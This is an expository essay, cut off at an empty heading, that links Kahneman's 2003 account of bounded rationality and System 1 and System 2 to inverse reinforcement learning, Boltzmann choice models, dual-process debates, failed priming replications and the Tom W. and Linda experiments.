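# Kahneman's account of bounded rationality and its use in modelling imperfect human choice

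## The rational agent and how goals are inferred from behaviour

Bounded rationality is the economist Herbert Simon's term for choice under limited knowledge and limited powers of calculation. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman (2003), in *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, used the term slightly differently, for the systematic ways in which people's beliefs and choices depart from those of an ideally rational agent. He explained many of these departures by a division between fast intuition and slow reasoning. His account bears on the work of economists and, more recently, computer scientists who try to infer what people want from what they do. This requires an assumption about how wants turn into actions, and the usual one has been that people choose well.

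Suppose a person who wants to diet passes a bakery on the way home, goes in and eats a doughnut. An observer, perhaps the designer of an app that recommends food, sees only the purchase and has to infer what the person wants. The person may value the doughnut more than the diet, or may value the diet more and have given in to temptation. The rational-agent model assumes that people have stable preferences, correct beliefs and the ability to find the best plan for satisfying those preferences. Under these assumptions, people always choose what is best for them by their own preferences, so the observer must conclude that the person valued the doughnut more.

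### The rational agent's problem

Economists and computer scientists model such problems as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (outside the bakery, at the counter, at home) and a set of actions (go in, walk on). Transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the present state and action. A reward function r(s, a) measures how much the person likes taking action a in state s. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards, so that a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. A policy π is a rule that specifies the person's action, or the probability of each action, in each state.

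The value V(s) of a state is the largest total of discounted reward that the person can expect from there on:

The value of a state s is the highest expected sum of discounted rewards that any policy can achieve starting from s:

V(s) = max over policies of the expected value of r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …, with s₀ = s.

Here r(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, and γ is the discount factor.

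Listing every possible future would take far too long. The mathematician Richard Bellman's equation avoids this by splitting the future into the next step and everything after it:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summing over next states s′

V(s) = max over a of Q(s, a)

When γ is below 1, exactly one V satisfies the equation, as Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods from economics and computer science. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a now and acting as well as possible afterwards. In each state, the rational agent takes the action with the largest Q.

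Discounting by a constant factor γ per step, which economists call exponential discounting, also keeps plans consistent over time. Suppose the doughnut brings 4 units of pleasure today and 5 units of regret tomorrow, and γ is 0.9 per day. At the counter it is worth 4 − 0.9 × 5 = −0.5, so the rational dieter refuses it. A week earlier, the same dieter would have multiplied both figures by 0.9⁷, giving a total of about −0.24, which is still negative. The plan and the act would agree for any rewards, because t extra days of delay multiply everything by the same γᵗ. Other ways of discounting lack this property. If the dieter instead divides each reward by one plus the delay in days, the doughnut is worth 4/8 − 5/9 = −0.06 a week ahead but 4 − 5/2 = 1.5 at the counter, so the dieter resolves to refuse it and then eats it. An observer who assumes exponential discounting therefore rules out this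 common kind of broken resolution before looking at any behaviour.

### Running the problem backwards

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a good policy for a reward function that its designers supply. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an observer who knows the states, actions and transitions tries to infer the reward function from someone's behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed the problem for "observed, optimal behavior". Economists already had a related theory, revealed preference, which infers preferences from choices. According to AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), work on eliciting preferences mostly concerns single decisions, whereas IRL handles long sequences of them.

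If the behaviour is optimal, each observed action must have a Q-value at least as large as that of every alternative in the same state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Oh's university lecture on Ng and Russell's 2000 paper, derives these inequalities from Bellman's equation. There are always many reward functions that satisfy them, including the useless one that assigns zero to everything. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward function that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from worse ones.

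Imperfect people make trouble for this method. If the dieter eats the doughnut on Monday and refuses it on Tuesday, in what looks like the same state, no reward function makes both choices strictly best. The only way out is to declare the two options exactly equal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, raised this objection to methods that demand a clear winner, and gave every possible path a probability instead. They described a path by its features, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, and took its reward to be a weighted sum of those features. They then looked for a distribution over paths whose average features match those of the observed paths and which has, subject to that, the highest entropy (roughly, the one that commits itself to nothing beyond the match). For a world without chance the answer is

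P(path) = exp(reward of path) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and better paths are exponentially more likely.

Their trial used GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering over 100,000 miles in twelve weeks on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. On trips outside the training set, the model's most likely route matched on average 78.79% of the distance of the route the driver took, and for 52.98% of trips the match was at least 90%. Rawat and Rust report this as nearly 80% of paths predicted correctly, which overstates the result. Always predicting the fastest route scored 72.38% and 43.12% on the same two measures, so the learned preferences improved prediction modestly. The trial tested only route predictions and had no independent record of what the drivers cared about. Such predictions can still be useful. Rawat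 and Rust describe a later system for Google Maps, fitted to 110 million trips, that improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

### The Boltzmann rule

The exponential in that formula also appears at the level of single choices. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, present the person in such models as someone who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomising. The bonus is a device that lets the observer treat poor actions as random mistakes. Take one state, with options of value Q(a). The person picks probabilities π(a) to maximise

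Σ π(a) Q(a) − (1/β) Σ π(a) log π(a).

The second term is the entropy of the choice, and a larger β makes it count for less. Differentiating with respect to π(a), with a multiplier μ for the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1, gives

Q(a) − (1/β)(log π(a) + 1) + μ = 0.

So log π(a) is βQ(a) plus a constant that is the same for every option, which means

π(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(a′)), summing over all options a′.

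This is the Boltzmann rule, and β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they approach the perfect agent, who always takes the best option.

If refusing the doughnut is worth one unit more to the dieter than eating it, the chance of eating it is 1/(1 + exp(β)), which is 27% at β = 1 and 1.8% at β = 4. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the diet or the doughnut is worth one unit more, and sees the dieter eat one doughnut. This multiplies the odds in favour of the doughnut by exp(β), so the same choice is stronger evidence about a careful chooser, who has a high β, than about a careless one. With β = 1 the odds are 2.7 to 1, and the observer still gives the diet a 27% chance. With β = 4 the odds are 55 to 1, and the diet's chance falls to 1.8%.

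For a whole trajectory τ, a sequence of states and actions, the observer multiplies the steps together:

P(τ) = P(s₀) × the product over t of π(aₜ | sₜ) p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

The reward function affects only the π terms, so the observer can ignore the other terms and search for the reward function that makes the observed actions most probable. Bayesian IRL instead combines this likelihood with prior probabilities over reward functions.

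Q can be calculated as if the agent will act perfectly from the next step on, or with the randomising bonus included in all later steps. In the second case, the maximum in Bellman's equation becomes a smooth one, V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s, a)), and log π(a | s) equals β(Q(s, a) − V(s)). Without chance or discounting, Q(sₜ, aₜ) is r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁), so summing log π over the steps cancels the V terms in pairs and leaves β times the total reward of the path, less a constant. At β = 1 this is the path formula of Ziebart and colleagues. They illustrate the difference with three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch of road. The smooth version gives each route a probability of a third. The version with perfect later action gives the separate route a half and the other two a quarter each, although the separate route is no better.

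### The economists' route to the same formula

In economists' dynamic discrete choice models, the person makes no mistakes. Rawat and Rust set out the derivation, which extends Daniel McFadden's 1973 work on single choices. Each option has an ordinary reward and a private shock ε(a), a passing taste that the person feels but the observer cannot see. The person chooses the option with the largest Q(s, a) + ε(a). The shocks are assumed to be independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail, with scale σ. The difference between two such draws follows a logistic curve, so with two options the person chooses the first with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(Q₁ − Q₂)/σ)). With any number of options, the result is the Boltzmann rule with β = 1/σ.

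Two researchers can thus fit the same data with the same numbers and disagree about what happened at the bakery. On the first reading, a dieter who eats the doughnut 27% of the time is lapsing each time. On the economists' reading, the craving on those days was strong enough to make the doughnut the better choice. How often the dieter eats can't show which reading is right, but the difference matters in practice because only the first gives someone a reason to steer the dieter away from the bakery. Rawat and Rust lean towards the economists, and find it unclear why anybody should care about the entropy of their own policy. One possible reply comes from work cited in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018), in which the Boltzmann rule is the best policy for an agent who starts out indifferent and can spend only limited effort on finding out which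 actions are good. On this account β measures that effort, so it is already a crude measure of bounded rationality.

### Random and systematic error

The Boltzmann model is too crude for the dieter on any reading. At any positive β, the better option is more probable, so a person who prefers the diet may eat the doughnut with a probability of 27% or 49%, but never 70%. If the observer sees seven doughnuts in ten visits, the best-fitting preference favours the doughnut by log(7/3)/β (0.85 units at β = 1, 0.21 units at β = 4). Adjusting β changes the size of the inferred preference but not its direction. More data do not help either. With the two earlier hypotheses and β = 1, seven doughnuts in ten visits put the odds at 55 to 1 for the doughnut, and seventy in a hundred put them above 10¹⁷ to 1. If the person in fact wants the diet but gives in most evenings, the observer wrongly becomes almost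 certain that the person prefers the doughnut.

Economists have long drawn this distinction. *Foundations of Behavioral and Experimental Economics* (2002), the background paper for the Nobel Prize that Kahneman shared with Vernon Smith, applies it to markets. Small, purely idiosyncratic departures from rationality would cancel out on average, leaving predictions for large groups about right, but systematic ones would call for revising the theory itself.

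Systematic error need not involve temptation. Cundy and Filan imagine a taxi driver on a five-by-five grid who knows the way to work by heart and, as a planning shortcut, reaches a nearby landmark by driving to work and then doubling back one square. An observer who assumes Boltzmann-rational steps would naturally infer that the driver keeps crossing the extra square because the driver likes it there. In their simulations, standard Bayesian IRL failed to recover the true rewards of such a driver, while a version that allowed for habitual routes stayed accurate. However, this was a toy problem, and the second method was designed to look for that kind of shortcut. Rawat and Rust found relatively little work on inferring the rewards of boundedly rational agents in either of the fields they surveyed.

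### Simon's satisficing

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) objected to the rational agent on computational grounds. He noted that "economic man" has to attach a value to every possible outcome, rank all outcomes consistently, and know which outcomes each action leads to, or at least their probabilities. He saw no evidence that people do this when a choice is at all complex. He proposed that they set an aspiration level, which separates satisfactory from unsatisfactory outcomes, and search until they find an option whose outcomes are all satisfactory. This procedure is now called satisficing. For example, someone selling a house decides that $15,000 is acceptable, hears offers one at a time, and takes the first that is at least that high. In chess, Simon estimated that sixteen moves from a middle-game position allow about 10²⁴ variations, whereas a search for a clearly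 winning line examined fewer than 100.

A satisficer can mislead an observer as badly as the dieter does. If the seller accepts $16,000 when waiting a little longer might have brought $25,000, an observer who assumes a maximiser has to conclude that the seller is in a hurry or expects poor offers. That may be true, but the seller may also have stopped looking simply because the offer was good enough.

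Simon introduced the phrase "bounded rationality" in 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, as shorthand for replacing perfect rationality with something that limited creatures could manage. Kahneman keeps the rational agent as a benchmark. He describes the rational-agent model as the starting point of his research with Amos Tversky and the main source of its null hypotheses, and they mapped the biases that separate people's actual beliefs and choices from the optimal ones. Simon's agent follows a procedure that suits its limits and may do fairly well with it, whereas Kahneman's errs in a predictable direction, so an observer who knows the direction can try to correct for it. That correction needs a formula, but Kahneman conceded that psychological theories of intuitive thinking cannot match the precision of the formal models they criticise.

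## Kahneman's 2003 account: two systems, accessibility and light monitoring

Kahneman first presented his account as a whole in his Nobel lecture in Stockholm on 8 December 2002. He published two revised versions the following year, *A Perspective on Judgment and Choice* (*American Psychologist*, September) and *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (*American Economic Review*, December). In *What Daniel Kahneman thought about economics*, Starmer and Sugden (2025), economists who knew him for many years, point out that the lecture hardly mentions economics and that Kahneman added most of the economic material for the December version.

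Kahneman began this research with Tversky in 1969. Their first paper, published in 1971, found that statistically trained researchers took far too little account of sample size in their informal judgments of evidence. The researchers even chose sample sizes for their own experiments informally, although they knew better. Kahneman and Tversky went on to study judgments of probability, choices between gambles and the effect of wording on choice. The 2003 papers explain the main results of this work by proposing that some thoughts come to mind much more easily than others and that people check the easy ones only lightly.

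### Perception, intuition and reasoning

Kahneman distinguishes intuition from reasoning and calls them System 1 and System 2, labels he borrowed from the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West. System 1 operations are fast, automatic, effortless, associative and often emotional, and they are hard to change because habit governs them. One example is reluctance to eat a piece of chocolate shaped like a cockroach, which arises at once and persists even when the person knows it is chocolate. System 2 operations, such as multiplying 17 by 258 or filling in a tax form, are slower, effortful and deliberately controlled. They happen one at a time and can follow rules.

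Kahneman and Tversky had assumed from the start that intuition lies between perception and reasoning. It is as quick and easy as seeing but, unlike seeing, it also deals with memories, ideas and things people have put into words. Kahneman therefore used what psychologists know about vision to make guesses about intuition.

In Kahneman's account, System 1 produces impressions, which are involuntary and need not be in words. A judgment is explicit and intentional, even if the person keeps it private, so System 2 plays some part in every judgment. Kahneman calls a judgment intuitive when it passes on an impression unaltered. A mistaken intuitive judgment therefore has two causes, a false impression from System 1 and a failure by System 2 to correct it. For example, people take blur as a sign of distance, so they overestimate how far away a mountain is on a hazy day. The impression is false because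 the visual system makes no allowance for haze. The judgment is also false because the observer, who knows that the day is hazy and could correct for it, does not think of doing so.

Kahneman decides which system an operation belongs to mainly by how much effort it takes. People have a limited capacity for mental effort, so effortful tasks disrupt each other, whereas an effortless task neither causes nor suffers much interference. In a dual-task experiment, participants perform the task under study while doing another demanding task, such as holding several digits in memory. They are then more likely to blurt out whatever comes to mind. Kahneman concludes that checking one's own thoughts takes effort and belongs to System 2.

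Kahneman warned that "System 2 monitors the activities of System 1" was only shorthand for a hypothesis about what would happen if something disrupted System 2. If people normally correct an intuition, a disruption such as a memory load should shift their answers towards what the intuition alone would have produced. Worse answers alone would be weak evidence for this, because a memory load would disrupt almost any task.

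### What comes to mind

Accessibility is the ease with which a thought comes to mind. Kahneman illustrates it with a set of blocks. When the blocks are stacked in a tower, a viewer immediately sees the tower's height but not the area the blocks would cover if laid flat. When they are laid flat, the reverse is true. The viewer can work out the less obvious measurement, but needs a reason to make the effort. Similarly, people who look at a set of lines see the average length without trying but need effort to work out the total.

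Many things affect accessibility. If a large green letter stands next to a small blue one, "green" comes to mind first, unless the viewer has been told to look for the small letter. "Team A beat team B" and "Team B lost to team A" report the same result but direct attention to different teams. Strong emotions and bodily needs make thoughts about the present need more accessible and other thoughts less so. On this view, a hungry dieter at a bakery may never weigh the doughnut against the diet, because the diet does not come to mind.

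People relying on intuition are also often unaware of the alternatives it leaves out, because doubt, according to Kahneman, is a phenomenon of System 2. They read an ambiguous shape as a letter when it appears in a row of letters and as a number when it appears in a row of numbers, without noticing that it could be something else. The psychologist Gary Klein found something similar among captains of firefighting companies, who rarely chose between options under pressure because only one occurred to them.

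Accessibility is a matter of degree, and practice increases it, so judgments that once took effort can become intuitive. A chess master walks past a game and announces "white mates in three" without slowing down, and an experienced nurse notices subtle signs of approaching heart failure. Kahneman therefore describes most intuitive behaviour, which he attributes to System 1, as skilled and successful. He cites an experiment in which people who chose a poster intuitively were happier with it than people who chose analytically.

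### A lax monitor

One of Kahneman's illustrations of lax monitoring comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), in which an experimenter asked to go ahead of people at a photocopier. When the experimenter had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed to a bare request and 93% agreed when the request came with a reason that added no information. With twenty pages, 24% agreed either way. People seem to have listened more carefully when the favour was larger. Kahneman oversimplifies these results when he says that people rejected a bare request but accepted almost anything that had the form of an explanation, including "because I want to make copies".

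Other studies that Kahneman cites found that people are worse at avoiding intuitive errors under time pressure, while doing another task, at the wrong time of day (evenings for morning people and vice versa) and, surprisingly, in a good mood. Intelligence, enjoyment of thinking and exposure to statistics all help, but mainly when people have a cue that there is an error to avoid. In a large study by LeBoeuf and Shafir, people who enjoy thinking were as susceptible as others to the wording of a question if they saw only one version, but were more consistent than others if they saw both.

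Higher stakes improve decisions less than an economist might expect. People try harder, but they may spend the extra effort defending a decision they have already made or dwelling on considerations that deserve little weight.

Kahneman lists five ways a person can arrive at a judgment or choice. The person may have an intuition and endorse it unchanged. They may adjust it for other considerations, usually by too little, or correct it for a bias they have recognised, sometimes by too much. They may block it because it breaks a rule they accept. Or no intuition comes, and they must work out the answer. Kahneman thought that endorsement and insufficient adjustment were the most common and that blocking was very rare, though he based this on casual observation. If he is right, a dieter can sincerely accept a rule against doughnuts and still break it most evenings, because the rule has no effect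 unless it comes to mind in time.

### The bat and the ball

The best-known evidence for light monitoring is a puzzle by the psychologist Shane Frederick. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Nearly everyone first thinks that the ball costs 10 cents. The correct answer is 5 cents, because if the ball costs x, the bat costs x + 1.00, so 2x + 1.00 = 1.10 and x = 0.05. Checking the answer of 10 cents is easier than solving the puzzle, since a 10-cent ball means a $1.10 bat and a total of $1.20.

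Frederick found that 47 of 93 Princeton students (51%) and 164 of 293 University of Michigan students (56%) gave the wrong answer. Kahneman concluded that these students had not checked their answers. He added that errors on this and similar puzzles predicted cheating and impatience for delayed rewards.

The error rates alone cannot show that the students failed to check. Suppose everyone first thinks of 10 cents, a share m of them checks, and a share c of those who check finds the right answer. The share of right answers is then m × c, which at Princeton was 46/93, or 0.49. This result is consistent with m = 0.49 and c = 1, meaning about half the students never check and the others always succeed. It is also consistent with m = 0.8 and c = 0.62, meaning most students check but many of those still fail.

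Later studies found both kinds of failure. In *The Cognitive Reflection Test Revisited*, Szaszi, Szollosi and colleagues (2017) had people think aloud while they took Frederick's short test of the bat-and-ball problem and similar puzzles. Of those who answered incorrectly, 39% did reflect on their first response, and a lack of relevant knowledge was a prominent cause of error. In *The Formation and Revision of Intuitions*, Meyer and Frederick (2023) reported 59 studies with 72,310 participants, mainly on the bat and ball. Some people solved it on the first try. Others, whom they called careless, said 10 cents but found the right answer once they learned that 10 was wrong. A third group, whom they called hopeless, could not or would not find it even then. Many participants stood by 10 cents even when shown simple arithmetic that contradicted it. Light monitoring explains the careless group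 well but not the hopeless one, because a reminder to check did not help them.

It is also unclear whether people who succeed do so by overriding an intuition. Bago and De Neys (2019), in *The Smart System 1*, asked people for a first answer under time pressure and a memory load, and then for a second answer in their own time. Most people were wrong both times, but many of those whose second answer was right had also got the first one right. Travers, Rolison and Feeney (2016), in *The Time Course of Conflict on the Cognitive Reflection Test*, tracked people's mouse cursors and found that even those who chose correctly were first drawn towards the tempting wrong answer. These findings may be compatible, since people can move the cursor towards 10 cents even if they would never have given that answer. Fast correct answers also fit Kahneman's view of skill, which implies that enough practice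 with arithmetic would make the right answer intuitive.

### One system or two

At the end of *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, Kahneman describes the rational agent in his own terms, as having a single cognitive system that reasons as faultlessly as an ideal System 2 and with as little effort as System 1. The people in his account have two systems, and their main characteristic is that they often act intuitively, which he distinguishes from reasoning poorly. Their behaviour depends less on what they can compute than on "what they happen to see at a given moment".

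Behavioural economists had mostly kept the rational agent and changed one thing about it. For example, they might let it discount hyperbolically, like a dieter who resolves a week ahead to refuse a doughnut and then eats it. In another 2003 paper, quoted by Starmer and Sugden, Kahneman described such agents as "fully rational, except for" one deviation that explains a family of anomalies. He thought these models could never move far from their original assumptions. He also doubted that they would build on one another, because economists who model a new anomaly tend to restore the rational assumptions that earlier models had changed.

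If the baker moves the doughnuts from the counter to a back shelf, a dieter who is a hyperbolic discounter, knows they are there and can get them just as easily will make the same decision, because the size and timing of the pleasure and the regret have not changed. Kahneman's agent may decide differently, because the doughnuts may no longer come to mind. An observer who fitted a discount rate to this agent's purchases would get a different rate for each layout of the shop, even though the agent's patience had not changed.

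A modeller can include the position of the doughnuts in the description of the state, but it is hard to know what else to include and how much each thing matters. Kahneman admitted that there was no general theory of accessibility and no prospect of one soon. Instead, he had a list of generalisations and ways to test each one, such as measuring how long people take to answer. For instance, changes are more accessible than absolute values, and averages are more accessible than sums.

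To predict behaviour in a given setting, Kahneman suggested asking what an impulsive agent would be tempted to do, whether this conflicts with a rule the person would endorse, and how likely the rule is to come to mind in time. These questions suggest a rough model in which a tempted person gives in with probability 1 − q, where q is the chance that the rule comes to mind and prevails. A dieter with q = 0.3 eats a doughnut on seven visits in ten, on average, while endorsing the diet throughout. The Boltzmann rule does not allow this for someone who prefers the diet. Kahneman identifies things that raise or lower q, such as hunger or a reminder, but gives no way to calculate it.

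Kahneman expected that building an intuitive agent into economic models would be hard, "especially for formal theorists", though he noted that economists had already absorbed an earlier wave of psychological findings, which had seemed similarly difficult. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture released in 2022, he said that he did not like to reduce cognitive processes to mathematical models and strongly preferred facts to theory.

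Starmer and Sugden think that Kahneman exaggerated the distance between himself and the economists. In their view, many behavioural economists use utility maximisation as a flexible way of representing what a reasonable person might consider, without believing that people obey the axioms of rational choice. They also argue that experimenters in both fields isolate an effect by studying one deviation at a time, and that knowledge does accumulate this way. Kahneman's own work partly supports them, since prospect theory, his and Tversky's theory of risky choice, has a maximising core. Their defence is strongest where an effect stays much the same across settings, and weaker in the bakery example, where the observer's estimate changes whenever the baker rearranges the shelves.

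### The dispute over dual-process theory

Each system has a list of features, and critics have long doubted that these features go together. Keren and Schul (2009), in *Two Is Not Always Better Than One*, questioned both the coherence of two-system theories and the experiments meant to support them. Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Mythical Number Two*, focused on whether a process is intentional, conscious, controllable and efficient (takes little mental effort). These four yes-or-no features allow sixteen combinations, but a theory with two types needs nearly all mental processes to fall into just two of them. They argued that evidence for this is missing and that well-established findings contradict it. For example, an experienced driver changes gear intentionally and can stop at will, as in System 2, yet needs hardly any of the effort that System 2 is supposed to require.

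Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, had already replied to earlier versions of this objection. They separated the features that define each type of process from those that tend to accompany it. They defined a Type 2 process as one that requires working memory, the small store in which people hold and manipulate information, and that lets people think through hypothetical situations. A Type 1 process does not need working memory and runs by itself once triggered. Speed, consciousness and the other features are only typical, so a fast Type 2 process or a slow Type 1 process does not refute the theory. Pennycook, De Neys and colleagues (2018), in *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology*, gave a similar answer to Melnikoff and Bargh, saying that the two had attacked a view that dual-process theorists did not hold.

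This reply works at least partly for Kahneman too, since he also used effort as his main test and treated accessibility as a continuum. But the narrower definition supports fewer conclusions about a particular choice. If speed is only a typical feature, a dieter who buys something quickly may have considered the purchase long ago and still endorse it, and a dieter who hesitates for a minute may have been inventing an excuse.

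De Neys proposes a more substantial revision in *Advancing Theorizing about Fast-and-Slow Thinking* (2023). He asks how people know when to start deliberating. If they can notice that an intuition conflicts with the correct answer only by working that answer out, they must already be deliberating before they have a reason to. Kahneman avoids the question by assuming that System 2 monitors continuously, but this is hard to reconcile with his evidence that monitoring takes effort. De Neys suggests that System 1 often produces several intuitions of different strengths at once, including the correct one. When two are almost equally strong, the person feels uncertain. Enough uncertainty starts deliberation, which continues until the uncertainty subsides.

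An earlier experiment in *Bats, Balls, and Substitution Sensitivity* (De Neys, Rossi and Houdé, 2013) supports part of this. People who said 10 cents were less confident in that answer than in their answer to a similar puzzle with no tempting mistake. If only System 2 could produce doubt, people who had not checked their answers should have felt equally sure of both. The revision keeps Kahneman's distinction between effortless and effortful thought but drops the assumption that the correct answer has to come from effortful thought. It also explains why someone can feel uneasy about a choice and make it anyway.

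### Priming and the replication crisis

Some of the evidence in the 2003 papers concerns priming, in which an earlier stimulus affects later thoughts or actions, and other automatic reactions. Much research of this kind has since failed to replicate. To show how quickly people evaluate things as good or bad, Kahneman described a "remarkable experiment" by John Bargh, who later criticised dual-process theory. Participants moved a lever as soon as any word appeared on a screen. Those who pulled it towards themselves were relatively faster for pleasant words such as "love", and those who pushed it away were relatively faster for unpleasant ones such as "vomit", although the meaning was irrelevant to the task.

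Rotteveel and colleagues (2015), in *On the automatic link between affect and tendencies to approach and avoid*, registered their methods in advance and tried to repeat two lever experiments that Bargh had published with Mark Chen in 1999. In the first, they asked 100 students to judge each word as good or bad. Pulling was 18 milliseconds faster than pushing for good words and 63 milliseconds slower for bad words. Both differences were in the predicted direction, but the data were more likely if there was no effect than if there was one, by a factor of 4.5 for good words and about two for bad words. The second experiment, like the one Kahneman described, did not ask for evaluations, and it also failed to reproduce the effect. Rotteveel and colleagues called their evidence against the effect only anecdotal. FORRT's *Consequences of Automatic Evaluation*, an entry in a catalogue of replications,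 lists no other attempt, so the finding is doubtful but not refuted.

The September paper cites a study by Schwarz and Clore in which people reported less satisfaction with their lives on rainy days, unless the interviewer had first asked about the weather. Kahneman used this as an example of people correcting a bias once they become aware of it. According to Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden (2015), the study interviewed just 84 people from a student telephone directory, whose average satisfaction on a ten-point scale was 6.57 on sunny days and 4.86 on rainy ones. The research-methods blog Data Colada compared the study with later data, including those of Feddersen and colleagues, and judged the evidence overwhelmingly inconsistent with current weather affecting reported life satisfaction. It added that the broader theory, that people use their mood as information, might still be right. But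 if rain does not lower people's answers, the study cannot show that they correct for it.

A third case is less direct. Kahneman wrote that mentioning a social group makes the group's stereotypical traits more accessible, so people more readily see them in someone's behaviour. *Registered Replication Report on Srull* (2018) tested a related claim from 1979, that exposure to hostile material leads people to see more hostility in a man's ambiguous actions. It found no effect large enough to detect routinely with current methods.

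Kahneman relied on priming much more heavily in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, the 2011 book that made the two systems famous. The best-known study in its priming chapter, by Bargh, Chen and Burrows, reported that students walked more slowly after working with words related to old age. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) notes that the study's two experiments had 30 participants each and found effects of 1.04 and 0.79 standard deviations. In 1998 another team found effects of only 0.25 and 0.29, neither statistically significant, and a further replication failed in 2012.

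Replication Index's *Reconstruction of a Train Wreck* (2017) examined 31 studies from the same chapter. Their median power, the chance that a study of that size would detect the effect it reported, was 57%, yet all 31 succeeded. If each study had a 57% chance of success, the probability of 31 successes would be 0.57³¹, or about one in 37 million. Many unsuccessful studies or analyses must have gone unreported.

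In a 2012 open letter to priming researchers, Kahneman warned that "I see a train wreck looming", though he still believed in the findings and was sceptical of replications by newcomers to the field. In a comment beneath the 2017 analysis, he conceded that he had "placed too much faith in underpowered studies". He recognised the irony that his first paper with Tversky had been about researchers who trust small samples. He still thought that stimuli could prime actions, but no longer that the effects were as large or as robust as his chapter had suggested. By the time of the 2022 lecture he had publicly retracted the chapter, and he described research on behavioural priming as "effectively dead".

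Sherman and Rivers consider this verdict too sweeping. In *A Final Word on Train Wrecks*, they accept that the field had problems but object that replicating hand-picked studies is not a systematic test. They maintain that social priming is robust in experiments that compare the same person's responses under different primes.

Kahneman said in the lecture that losing the priming evidence had not changed any of his important opinions about how the mind works. He offered this as an example of beliefs outliving the evidence for them, without claiming that it was a good defence of his account. A better defence is that accessibility and light monitoring also rest on dual-task experiments and on puzzles like the bat and ball. The failed replications do weaken the idea that cues people barely notice control their behaviour. An observer who wants to know why the dieter bought a doughnut still has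 reason to ask whether the doughnuts were in plain view, but much less reason to ask whether a passing word on a poster influenced the choice.

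## Tom W., Linda and the colonoscopy patients: answering an easier question

People often have to judge how likely something is, or how much it is worth, without having an answer ready. In *Representativeness Revisited*, Kahneman and Frederick (2002) proposed that people then often answer an easier question, usually without noticing, and called this attribute substitution. A person who means to judge one attribute, such as probability, instead reports another that comes to mind more readily, such as similarity to a stereotype. System 2 could catch the error but, as with the bat and the ball, it often does not check.

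The idea grew out of Kahneman and Tversky's work in the 1970s on heuristics, or mental shortcuts, for judging uncertain things. One was representativeness, judging how probable something is by how well it fits a stereotype. The 2002 version covers every kind of judgment, including judgments of value. It can be tested by asking one group to judge similarity and another to judge probability. If people substitute similarity for probability, the two groups should give the same answers, even where the correct answers differ.

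### Tom W.

Kahneman and Tversky published such a test in 1973. One group estimated the share of graduate students in each of nine fields. On average, they thought humanities and education was the largest field, with 20% of students, and library science the smallest, with 3%. Two more groups read a sketch of an invented student, Tom W., who was intelligent but uncreative, liked order and tidy systems, made corny puns and had little sympathy for other people. One of these groups ranked the nine fields by how closely Tom W. resembled a typical student in each. The other group, graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely he was to be in each. This group also read that the sketch dated from his time in high school and came from personality tests of doubtful validity.

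Because the sketch was poor evidence, the probability ranking should have roughly followed the sizes of the fields. Kahneman reports that the ranking instead correlated 0.98 with similarity and −0.63 with estimated field size. The second correlation is negative because the experimenters had written the sketch to fit the smaller fields.

Even a reliable sketch would not justify ignoring size. Suppose it fits 30% of library science students and 5% of students in humanities and education. By Bayes' rule, the chance of each field is proportional to its share of students times the share of them who fit the sketch:

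library science: 0.03 × 0.30 = 0.009

humanities and education: 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.010

Library science students are six times as likely to fit, yet Tom W. is slightly more likely to be in humanities and education.

People do use their knowledge of field sizes when they have nothing else to go on. Kahneman and Tversky (1996) point out in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* that when participants made predictions about a student without reading a sketch, their rankings followed the sizes closely. The 0.98 is a correlation between group averages over nine fields, so individuals will have agreed less well than it suggests. Chan and Feldman plan a larger test, repeating the studies in the 1973 paper with 800 online participants. Rahal (2024), in *The Representativeness Heuristic Revisited*, approved their proposal before they collected any data.

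### Linda

Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants ranked eight statements about her present life, including "Linda is a bank teller" and "Linda is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement". Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second statement cannot be more probable than the first.

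In the group that ranked the statements by similarity, 85% put "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller". This is reasonable, since Linda sounds more like a feminist bank teller. In the group that ranked them by probability, 89% did the same, an error known as the conjunction fallacy.

The wording cannot be the whole explanation, although people who see both statements may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tested this in 1983 by giving each person only one of the two statements, in a list of five. The feminist bank teller still had an average rank of 3.3 and the bank teller 4.4, where 1 is the most probable (quoted by Collins in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*).

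### The dispute with Gigerenzer

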